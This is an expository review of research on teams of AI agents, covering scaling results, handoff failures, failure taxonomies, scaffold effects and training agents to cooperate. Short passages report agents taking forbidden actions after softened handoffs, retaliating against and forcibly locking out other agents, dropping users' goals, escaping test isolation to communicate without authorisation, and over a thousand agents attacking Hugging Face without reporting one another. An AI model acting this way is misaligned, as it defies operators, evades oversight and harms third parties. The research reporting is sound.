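The best evidence for very large teams comes from Microsoft Research. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, argue that an orchestrator limits the size of a team, because it has to plan everyone's work and read everyone's results. Agensh has none. Each agent, or worker, runs the same loop:

1. The worker reads the goal, the current state of the project and its colleagues' findings.
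2. It picks a subtask and announces the claim. If two claims overlap, the workers settle the matter by direct message.
3. It does the work in a private copy of the project.
4. It tests the result and keeps revising until it meets the criteria for that subtask.
5. It merges the result into the shared project, resolves any conflicts with other people's changes, and starts again.

The self-organised teams in Mieczkowski and colleagues' study were typically slower than one agent. Agensh scales much further, perhaps partly because its private copies and announced claims guard against some of the collisions those teams had.

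Zhan and colleagues tested Agensh on the five hardest tasks in ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing software from scratch without internet access. Every team used GPT-5.6 Sol and had six hours. The score is the share of tests that the rebuilt software passes. On pandoc, a document converter, the score rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024. The average over all five tasks was 19.31% with one agent, 20.68% with eight, 26.52% with 32 and 28.78% with 128.

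These results show that teams can keep improving well beyond a handful of agents, although the gains did shrink. On pandoc, each doubling of the team added an average of 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents, and 1.4 points from there to 1,024. The results also fit the pattern Kim and colleagues found, since a single agent scored well below 45% and large software projects contain many parts that different agents can write separately.

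But the teams had equal time, not equal amounts of computation. The largest team worked for 6,144 agent-hours and the single agent for six. Under a deadline, a team can score higher just by working faster. The experiment therefore shows that 1,024 agents can do in six hours what one agent can't do in that time, but it leaves open whether one agent could do it in a month.

### Speed or intelligence?

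In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that large teams of agents mostly add speed. More agents help a good deal in solving a problem sooner, but when the aim is to solve a harder problem, the gains "often diminish incredibly quickly and may even saturate". In Naam's comparison, these gains fall far below what forecasts of runaway AI progress assume. Naam concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would probably not make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless someone finds much better ways to divide those problems. Naam also says that the experimental data are thin and that the conclusion could change.

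Ord compares adding agents with letting one agent reason for longer. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes Ord's main example, in which a team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each member therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent. Because the members worked in parallel, the team could in theory finish in about half the time.

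Ord expresses this with a number λ, which economists call the "stepping on toes" parameter. Multiplying the number of agents by N helps as much as giving one agent N^λ times as many tokens. In the example, four agents with half the tokens each match one agent, so 4^λ × ½ = 1 and λ is 0.5. Overall, Ord estimates that ten times as many agents help as much as three to five times as many tokens, which makes λ roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

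Amdahl's law, Ord's range and the Ringelmann law imply very different values for a large team, because they measure different things.

| Agents | Speed-up if agents can share 95% of the work | Worth in one agent's tokens (Ord) | Independent answers in a debate (c = 0.57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3–5 times | 1.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9–25 times | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 27–125 times | 1.75 |

Ord's curve has no ceiling. According to Clark, Ord had hoped that λ would be lower. Ord thinks that at these values of λ, large teams could raise the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Naam and Ord agree that returns diminish but disagree about how fast, so they draw nearly opposite conclusions.

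With equal computation, most of the evidence favours letting one agent reason for longer over adding agents. If λ is below 1, a team that divides one agent's tokens among its members always does worse than that agent. The losses on planning are an extreme case. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, one agent with five times the tokens gained 12.4 percentage points on school mathematics, while five agents that answered once and voted gained nothing. But Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents did much better than a single agent on financial analysis with the same computation. That can't happen if λ is below 1, so λ must depend on the task, and adding agents can sometimes make answers better as well as faster.

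Naam's distinction is harder to maintain with extra computation. If a checker can recognise a right answer, more attempts solve problems that one agent would usually fail, and large teams have produced mathematical proofs with such a checker. Without one, the results on voting and debate support Naam, at least for copies of small models.

Agensh could in principle help show whether a larger team gains anything that one agent couldn't gain with more time. On pandoc, teams of 8, 32 and 128 agents first scored above 30% at the 90-, 60- and 30-minute checkpoints, respectively. A team 16 times as large was therefore about three times as fast. This corresponds to a λ of 0.4, slightly below Ord's range, although checkpoints half an hour apart give only a rough estimate. If Ord's range applies, 128 agents working for six hours should achieve as much as one agent working for 2.5 to 7.5 days. A single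 agent given that long should then also pass about 51% of the tests. If it stalled well below that, the larger team would have gained something that extra time can't provide.

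## How agents working together fail

A single agent has everything it has read and tried in its context until the window fills. In a team, each agent depends on messages and files from the others. Information can get lost, arrive too late, or arrive intact and have no effect.

### How a requirement becomes a suggestion

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a handoff that fails even though nothing is omitted. A company wants to send a vendor a document that includes some non-public security controls, and there is a deadline.

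1. A reviewer agent reads the full policy. It reports that the company must not send the document without approval from a security review, and that the approval is missing. It recommends requesting approval.
2. A second agent turns this report into a handoff for the agent that will act. The handoff still includes the missing approval, but describes it as a formality that can wait and shouldn't hold up the deadline.
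3. The executor receives the handoff but not the policy. It acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

A program that checked the handoff for missing topics would find none. What has gone is the order to stop.

Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 trials with six model configurations, and in every trial the reviewer had identified the problem correctly. Executors chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of trials when the handoff left the problem for somebody else to deal with, and in none when the software passed on the reviewer's judgment unchanged.

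The researchers then repaired a set of damaged handoffs by adding back four facts: that the task must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the executor to check its authorisation instead reduced them to 1.6%, but left the handoff just as misleading for any other agent that might use it.

These rates don't show how often this happens in real companies. The researchers chose conditions that put pressure on the requirement, and their executors had instructions not to stop for a mere caveat.

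### Notes written from other notes

Software can prompt an agent to write a better handoff, but the agent can include only what it has already worked out. According to *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Codex instructs the agent to include progress, key decisions, constraints, next steps and any critical data.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much a description of the rules helps models win 56 small text games whose rules are hidden. In one game, two lamps display the settings that two dials need, and the player has to discover this by experiment. The weakest of the six models tested won 0.6% of games without help and 95.8% with a description of at most 300 characters, so a note of that length is long enough to convey the rules.

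Liu tested six models in two setups. In one, a single agent played a game eight times and kept its full history. In the other, eight agents played once each in sequence, and each passed the next only a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four.

In one variation, every new agent received the complete record of the earlier rounds. The chain then did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm in itself. In another, the next agent still got only a 300-character note, but the agent writing it could read the complete record. This recovered 70–82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Most of that loss therefore came from writing each note from only the previous note and a single round. Some rules become apparent only after several rounds, and by then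 the notes no longer contained the evidence from the early ones.

Asking for evidence, or for a list of what was confirmed and what was still open, did little to reduce the loss of information. Stronger models no longer lost information in the easier games, but they did in harder ones, which weaker models couldn't learn at all.

This is easy to fix when the records are short. The scaffold can save the full history and have the agent write each summary from it rather than from the last summary. In a project that has run for weeks, the history may be too long to read, and then the agent has to search it.

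### Outdated views and unchecked claims

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations and each had private files. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Lead agents often submitted their work before hearing back from the agents they had contacted, and this became more common as teams grew. Some final reports listed documents as "not provided" when another agent had them and the lead had never asked for them. In one software release, the security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but the release agent shipped it anyway because nothing in the system made the block binding.

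The researchers found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no web access, the others accepted this and none retried. Checks took place only where the software enforced them. In the financial report example, D and A would probably accept C's revenue figures without checking them.

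Shekkizhar and colleagues labelled most of the logs automatically and may have missed exceptions, and they don't estimate how often each failure occurs. There is some evidence that newer models are less easily misled. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which gave false reports at a fixed rate. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when false reports were frequent, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The scouts' reports overlapped, so an agent could identify the unreliable scout by noticing contradictions, which is easier than deciding to check a claim that nothing contradicts.

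### Fourteen types of failure

The best-known classification of these problems comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They collected logs from seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, including programming and mathematics. Six annotators read about 150 logs, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and named each type of failure as they found it, until further logs produced no new types.

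Three annotators then labelled the same logs independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model that labelled further logs matched the human labels 94% of the time.

| Category | Failure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task | An agent breaks a stated requirement |
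| | Disobeying the role | An agent does another agent's job |
| | Repeating steps | An agent redoes finished work |
| | Losing history | An agent forgets recent messages and returns to an earlier state |
| | Missing the end | An agent doesn't recognise when it should stop |
| Between agents | Resetting | A conversation restarts and loses its progress |
| | Not asking | An agent proceeds with unclear information |
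| | Derailing | The team drifts away from the task |
| | Withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something that another needs |
| | Ignoring | An agent disregards what another tells it |
| | Mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping early | The team finishes before reaching the goal |
| | Incomplete checking | Nobody checks the result, or only part of it |
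| | Incorrect checking | A check passes a wrong result |

Specification problems made up more than two-fifths of the failures, problems between agents about a third, and verification problems just over a fifth. The most common single failure, repeating steps, accounted for about one in six.

These failures combined in one logged run. A supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. Almost at the start of the task, the phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and didn't pass on what it had read. The supervisor didn't ask why the login had failed, and the task failed after several more attempts.

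The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Each was tested on a different benchmark, so these failure rates can't be used to rank them. The systems also used models such as GPT-4o that are now far behind, so the rates are a poor guide to how often teams of agents fail in late 2026, though people still cite them for that.

Several of the 14 failures are lapses by a single agent, such as repeating a step, forgetting a message or acting against its own reasoning. A better model should make these rarer, and it would probably have reported the phone number. But no model can follow a requirement that the developer left out, or use a fact that only another agent has when neither agent knows it is relevant. A better model also doesn't supply a missing verifier, although it may write one if asked.

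Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough to stop groups of agents from failing, since organisations of capable people also fail when they are badly designed. When they changed the roles and structure of ChatDev, a simulated software company, but kept the same model, the system's score on a set of programming tasks rose from 25% to about 41%. The design clearly mattered, but the redesigned team still failed most of the tasks, and the experiment doesn't show how much a stronger model would have gained with the old design.

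### Old and new models on a shared project

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments compared several generations of its models. In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and could search wherever they liked. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

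The team therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. However, roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the main directories, and the separate agents had been told to look inside them. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Only 12 flaws turned up with both methods, so a developer would gain by using both. Finding flaws is also an easy case for a team, because one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work.

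Building software together is harder. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game. An agent proposes a change to the shared code in a pull request, and the change takes effect when someone merges it.

| Model | Pull requests merged | Work on one another's files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few in large teams | Low |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Low |
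| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the teams using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests and abandoned a large share because they conflicted. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. Giving agents fixed roles or making one the chief executive made little difference. All the games the teams made were bad, so smoother coordination didn't produce a better product.

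Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started a game at the same moment, 18 of them created code branches with the same name. In another test, each agent had to build something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer or a compiler. A group of people would probably have chosen more varied projects. When copies compete for a limited resource, this similarity can lead to many wasted requests. In one run, agents sent 2.4 million requests to a job queue that accepted only 117.

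Anthropic also tested agents with conflicting goals. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the other two. With every model, the agents at first treated each other's changes as sabotage and retaliated. Outcomes after four hours, over 120 runs per model, differed greatly. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of those one agent had first taken control by force.

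No program can follow all three instructions, so a truce stops the damage without finishing the work. In many successful runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. In several runs with Mythos 5, they held a performance contest instead, and the losing agents gave up what their users had asked for.

Newer models coordinated better in these experiments, but not strictly in order of capability. Sonnet 5 shared code better than Mythos Preview, for example, which suggests that coordination is partly a separate skill.

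### One agent for everyone, or one each

People increasingly have their own agents, and these agents often need the same calendar or budget. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested 77 such scenarios with up to five models. They compared a single agent serving every user with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. The table gives average scores in percent. For the computing budget and the code queue, 100 is the best possible result. For the clinic, the score is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

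| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication, and the single agent met it about twice as often as the team did.

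The causes varied by task. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. In the code queue, teams rarely merged the most valuable changes first. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient but booked a later day to avoid moving someone else's routine appointment. They did better when they couldn't send messages and had only the shared patient notes (81.0% against 69.5% in comparable runs).

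With the personal assistants, the special request often arrived too late. It was sent to the ordering agent in at least 94% of cases, but it reached that agent's context before the order went through in only 47–67%.

Different fixes worked in different places:

- **Computing budget:** An extra agent with instructions to rank everyone's jobs by value brought teams of four and eight above the single agent, but not teams of 16.
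- **Code queue:** Teams reached 97% when they knew the release manager's priorities and a lead agent dropped the least important change.
- **Clinic:** Firmer instructions about booking, and about acting on information from relatives, raised Opus 5's team to 95.3% and Sonnet 5's to 91.8%. The single agent's scores come from runs without these instructions.
- **Personal assistants:** Putting one agent in charge of placing the order helped no more than simply trying again. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 45.5% for trying again.

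Most of these fixes are simple, but someone had to diagnose the failure before choosing one. The scenarios were also small enough for one agent to handle, so they measure the drawbacks of using a team but little of what a team can add. And a single agent isn't always an option, since two companies negotiating a contract, for example, won't want to share one.

### How large should a team be?

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turn the cost of coordination into a model of firms whose members can be people or AI agents. Each firm has a level of skill, L, and a level of coordination, y. With m members, output per member is

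L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^y × 1/(1 + m)

The exponential represents the gains from dividing up the work, which are large at first and then level off. The factor (1 + m)^y represents what members gain by building on one another's work, and 1/(1 + m) represents the attention they lose by having more colleagues. The last two factors multiply to (1 + m)^(y − 1), which shrinks as the firm grows if y is below 1.

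The best size is where one more member would add as much through the division of work as it would cost in coordination. In proportional terms, the gain is 1.75/(1 + m)² and the cost is (1 − y)/(1 + m). Setting them equal gives

m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

The paper's example assigns human specialists y = 0.75, which makes the best size 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. It assigns human coordinators y = 0.97, which makes the best size 1.75/0.03 − 1, or about 57. The best size, m*, doesn't depend on skill. Doubling L doubles the output of a firm of any size, so six members remain best if y is 0.75.

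The table shows output per member when L is 5.

| Members | y = 0.75 | y = 0.97 | y = 1.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 13.8 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| 57 | 10.1 | 24.7 | 31.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 23.3 | 35.3 |

As y approaches 1, the best size grows without limit. When y is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per member, so only the size of its market limits its growth. When y is just below 1, the best size matters little in practice. At y = 0.97, a firm of 1,000 produces only about 6% less per member than a firm of 57, and far more in total.

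All of this follows from a formula that Imas and colleagues chose for illustration and call a little "ad hoc". They didn't estimate the 1.75, or any value of y, from data on AI teams. Their general model makes broader assumptions, but it also takes the level of coordination as given. They call it an empirical question whether AI can cross the threshold, and when.

They give some reasons to think it might. People have limited attention, knowledge they can't put into words, and careers to consider. Copies of a model share weights and can pass on their entire working state. Liu's experiment supports part of this, since agents that received the full record lost nothing. But if each of 1,000 agents had to read the full records of the other 999, reading would soon take up most of their time. The experiments with Claude also suggest that identical copies duplicate work and can make the same mistakes.

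The available measurements are well below the threshold. In this model, a large firm's total output grows roughly as m^y, so y plays a similar role to Ord's λ. Ord's range of 0.5 to 0.7 would imply a best size of about three to five. The comparison is loose because Ord measured what extra agents are worth in tokens, not output.

Better coordination could also make some failures worse. In Anthropic's simulations of a consultancy and a software team, groups of agents found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during testing found a way to communicate and acted together without authorisation.

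## How much the structure around the model contributes

Some failures in agent teams went away when researchers changed the scaffold, and others when they changed the model. Every benchmark score depends on both, so when a new system beats an old one, it can be hard to tell which caused the improvement.

In Anthropic's test, tool search raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 with the tool scored 39.1 points higher than Opus 4 without it. The tool accounts for 25 of those points (64%) if a developer adds it before upgrading the model, but 8.6 points (22%) if the developer upgrades first. The two changes partly fix the same mistakes, so each accounts for more of the gain when it is made first.

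The tool removed 49% of Opus 4's errors and 42% of Opus 4.5's. Its benefit in points fell by two-thirds, mostly because Opus 4.5 had fewer errors to remove.

### One model in two scaffolds

PostTrainBench measures how much an AI system can improve an open-weight model by training it further. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports results for several Claude models and for Locus, a specialised research scaffold built by the company Intology.

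| System | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9 |
| Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 23.2 |
| Opus 5 without a special scaffold | 34.1 |
| Fable 5 | 41.8 |
| Opus 5 in Locus | 44.7 |

Locus raised Opus 5's score by 10.6 points, about as much as the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. At the pace of the past year, models gain that much in four or five months. The table has no result for Fable 5 in Locus, so we can't tell from it whether the advantage lasts. With more computation, Locus also trained models that together beat the official human-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, so part of its value may be that it can use extra computation.

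Other comparisons give effects of similar size. Redesigning ChatDev added about 16 points with the same model, and Opus 4.8 gained 24.5 points at the simulated software company when a shell replaced the catalogue of tools. By comparison, newer models scored up to 18 points more than Opus 4.5 on MCP-Atlas. Changing the scaffold can therefore matter as much as moving to a new generation of models, so comparisons between models in different scaffolds are unreliable. But the shell was simpler than the catalogue it replaced, so a large scaffold effect isn't necessarily an argument for more structure.

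*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could leave files for one another in a shared directory with the same number of agents working separately. The directory was the only added structure, and the agents had no assigned roles. Only the best result among the separate agents counted.

On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of k communicating agents solved as many tasks as 4k separate ones, and the advantage grew with k. On a puzzle about packing shapes made of squares, four communicating copies of Opus 4.6 scored 0.922. The best of four separate copies scored 0.893, and the previous record was 0.894. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents shrank a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best human solution.

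These gains are much larger than those from debate among small models. The likely reason is that the agents could share partial results whose value a score had confirmed, whereas agents in a debate mostly exchange opinions. Park and colleagues found that agents working separately may do better when computation is limited or there is no clear measure of progress. Success rates on ARC-AGI-3 were low, at no more than about 8% for Sonnet 4.6, so even large relative gains were small in absolute terms.

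### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), reviewed seventy years of AI research in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and general methods that could use more computation overtook these programs. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton recommends two general methods, search and learning.

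Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's first reasoning models, made a similar case in June 2025, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He called scaffolds a crutch and said that "the ideal harness is no harness". Before reasoning models, developers had built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Reasoning models then did the same job when given only the question, and the extra structure often made their results worse.

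Brown expected routers, which choose a model for each request, to disappear as well, because OpenAI wanted a single model for everything. Brown admitted that this could be wrong, and GPT-5 still had a router when OpenAI released it two months later. Brown advised against spending six months building something that the next model might make useless.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a newer example in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026). Earlier in the year, OpenAI had written a set of skills, which are instructions that show a model the right way to do things inside the company. According to a Chinese account of the interview by 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*, these were "net negative" for the Astra model, which found better methods than those they described. Astra can also operate ordinary software much as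 a person does, so it no longer needs developers to write a connector for each program. These are a company's claims about its own product, but they fit the finding that a catalogue of tools made no detectable difference once an agent had a shell.

Brown also thinks a heavy scaffold should count against a claim to have reached AGI. In a May 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown said existing models could probably write a thought-provoking novel with the right scaffold. Brown would have accepted that as AGI in 2017, but now wants to see "a pretty light scaffold, if anything". Lighthill made a similar complaint about heuristics in 1973. If people have to build new structure for each kind of task, they are supplying part of the generality.

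### What a better model still needs

Brown accepts that thinking can't replace looking something up. If a model hasn't memorised a person's date of birth and has no web access, reasoning for longer won't produce it. This morning's share price didn't exist when the model's training ended, and a company may not want its unpublished accounts in the weights of a model that other people use. Such facts have to come from a search index or a database, however good the model is.

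Brown is also happy for a model to have a tool that checks whether a chess move is legal, but objects to a scaffold that lets the model make an illegal move, reports the error and gives it another try. A robot can't undo breaking something, but it can simulate an action before taking it. Independent checkers and enforced permissions also remain useful with a better model, because they don't depend on its judgement.

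A scaffold that runs many attempts and keeps the ones that pass a test fits the advice in Sutton's essay, because it is a form of search and improves with more computation. Structure that records somebody's opinion about how to do the work, such as fixed roles or a prescribed order of steps, is the most likely to become obsolete. Brown made the related point that a company that collects data to train a model on its own tasks can use the same data on the next model, so better models don't make that effort worthless.

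### Brown's ten per cent

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The agents used 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. Brown, who now works on multi-agent systems, discussed the result with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026). He described multiple agents as a way to use more computation in parallel instead of waiting three years for a single agent to answer. This approach is less efficient than using a single agent because no agent has all the context.

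Brown would give the multi-agent system less than 10% of the credit for the result, according to the Chinese translation in 林 (2026), *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*. Brown gives most of it to a very strong general model that can keep working for a long time, and thinks agent teams get too much attention because they are new and striking.

Imas and colleagues cite this figure as though it covered recent breakthroughs in general, but in the interview Brown was talking only about this problem. The figure is also a judgement, not a measurement. OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent, and its published comparisons stopped at about 16 agents. Brown said it would be very hard to find out how much 10,000 agents add over 1,000, because experiments of that size are so expensive.

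The tool search example shows why a single percentage would be questionable even with more data. OpenAI had reported a result for only one of the four combinations of a weaker or stronger model with one agent or many. The team of agents was indispensable for a result this year if a single agent would have needed decades, and the model was indispensable too if a weaker one would have failed with any number of agents. Brown works on these systems and might be expected to exaggerate their importance, so Brown's opinion is good evidence that a large team needs a strong model. It is weak evidence that the same model would have managed without the team.

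OpenAI evidently still sees a use for scaffolds. 林 reports that the company opened its own scaffold and its controls for multiple agents to outside developers twelve days after the interview appeared.

### Letting a program design the system

If people design scaffolds badly, a program might do it better. Even a small team of agents has an enormous number of possible designs. Suppose each of five agents can have one of ten prompts and run on one of four models. That gives 40^5, or about 100 million, combinations. Each agent may or may not send its output to each of the other four, so there are 20 possible links and 2^20, or about a million, ways to connect the team. Together, these choices allow about 10^14 designs, although many are the same team with its members in a different order.

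A typical search samples this space in a loop:

1. A language model reads the descriptions and scores of earlier designs, often with logs of what went wrong, and proposes a new one. It might rewrite a prompt, remove an agent or add a checker.
2. The software runs the new design on a set of sample tasks and calculates its score.
3. It stores the design and the score in an archive, and the loop starts again.

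Existing methods differ mainly in what they change and when. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) reviews the field and describes GPTSwarm, which treats a team of agents as a graph that a program can optimise, and EvoAgentX, which evolves a population of agents. MAS-ZERO designs a team for each new task without prior training, but doesn't adapt the team while it runs. ReSo trains a separate model to score contributions, which requires labelled data.

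Most of the cost comes from step 2. Testing 100 designs on 50 tasks takes 5,000 runs, which cost $2,500 at 50 cents each. A company that will use the design thousands of times can afford this, but the test covers only a tiny fraction of the possible designs. The search therefore relies on the model to propose sensible ones, as in the planning systems where a checker decides whether to accept the model's proposals.

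Picking the best of many designs can also make luck look like progress. If all 100 designs have a true success rate of 50% and every run is independent, the best of them will still score about 68% on 50 tasks. To measure the real improvement, a developer needs a second set of tasks that the search never used.

Some designs do carry over. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune had a language model write new agents as code, and the best ones kept their advantage on other kinds of task and with other models of the time. It is less clear that a design's advantage will last through several generations of models. OpenAI's written skills went from helping to hindering within a year, and an automatic search can produce instructions that become outdated just as quickly. The search itself is easier to reuse because a developer can run it again with the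 next model, though they have to pay for each run.

### Training agents to divide the work

Another option is to train the model to organise a team by itself. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that this training would replace hand-written teams. Its main example of a hand-written team was Anthropic's Claude Research, whose prompts specified roles such as a citations agent and fixed in advance how many agents to start. The system did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens, so much of the gain may come from the extra computation.

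Epoch AI argued that teams of agents would remain useful even if the prompts did not. Suppose a job has five independent subtasks that take 10,000 tokens each. A single agent doing them in turn would reach the end of the fifth with 40,000 tokens of irrelevant text in its context, all of which must stay in memory. If five agents took one subtask each, none would hold more than 10,000 tokens. It is not known how many jobs divide this neatly, though Epoch AI believes that most economically relevant ones do.

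In the usual form of training, a team of agents attempts a task and is rewarded if the answer is right. Training then makes every agent's behaviour more likely after a success and less likely after a failure. Because the whole team shares one reward, it is hard to tell which agent earned it, and an agent that did excellent work in a failed attempt is penalised as much as the one that caused the failure.

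This signal can be weak. If a good decision by a lone agent raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%, about 50 attempts with the decision and 50 without are enough to make the difference roughly twice its standard error. In a large team, the same decision by one member might raise the chance only from 50% to 52%. This effect is ten times smaller, and the number of attempts needed grows with the square of that factor, so it takes about 5,000 of each kind. One remedy is to rerun the task without a given agent and reward that agent for the difference, but this requires at least one extra run for each agent.

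Training can also get stuck. Imas and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI researchers, agents in multi-agent training readily settle into working independently. To see why, suppose two agents succeed 50% of the time working alone and could reach 70% by exchanging useful messages, but neither can do this yet. An agent that starts writing careful messages wastes effort while the other ignores them, and an agent that starts reading messages fills its context with useless text. Either change alone lowers the score, so training discourages both, even though together they would raise it.

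The Chinese company Moonshot dealt with both problems in the agent swarm for its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026. It trained only the orchestrator and left the models that do the subtasks unchanged, so training adjusted only how the system divided the work. Early in training, Moonshot also gave the orchestrator a bonus for starting agents in parallel. It gradually reduced this bonus to zero, because otherwise the orchestrator would eventually start useless agents to collect it. Moonshot reported that swarms of up to 100 agents finished tasks up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

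OpenAI gives its agents even less structure. In most scaffolds, Brown explained in the interview, an agent that doesn't understand its subtask can't contact the other agents, so it must either stop and ask the orchestrator or guess. OpenAI lets any agent send a message straight into another's context at any time, provides a few similar operations, and trains the agents together on shared tasks. The agents then formed hierarchies that nobody had prescribed, including something like middle managers. The joint training was only one source of this organisation. Brown said that OpenAI also gives the agents some guidance on sensible ways to communicate, and that the models had already been trained on a great deal of text about how people organise work.

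Training agents to cooperate doesn't determine what they cooperate on. In July 2026, more than 1,000 agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and none reported the others. Brown thinks this is because reporting would have brought them no reward and might have prevented one.

### Roles that agents choose for themselves

Dochkina tested whether agents need assigned roles in more than 25,000 task runs with eight models. The tasks were invented business problems, such as planning a change to a company's security systems. Another model scored the answers from 0.25 to 1. The table shows the average scores of teams of eight GPT-4.1 mini agents on the two harder task levels.

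| Arrangement | How agents get their roles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns all the roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents take turns, and each reads the finished work so far before picking a role or sitting out | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Agents announce the roles they intend to take, then all decide | 0.510 |
| Shared | Agents see the roles from earlier tasks, and all decide at once | 0.503 |

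The sequential arrangement also scored higher than a coordinator in teams of 16 with stronger models. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 14%, from 0.767 to 0.875, and the scores of two open models by about 12%.

Dochkina concludes that agents should have a mission and a fixed order, but no assigned roles. However, the comparison doesn't isolate roles, because agents in the sequential arrangement can read what the earlier ones have finished, while those under a coordinator work without seeing one another's results. A separate test varied only whether eight agents had fixed roles, and the effects were much smaller. Letting agents choose their roles raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered that of GLM-5, an open model, from 0.574 to 0.519. Yet GLM-5 was one of the models that did better in the sequential arrangement, so reading finished work probably explains more of the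 gain than choosing a role. The drawback of the sequential arrangement is that each agent has to wait for all the ones before it.

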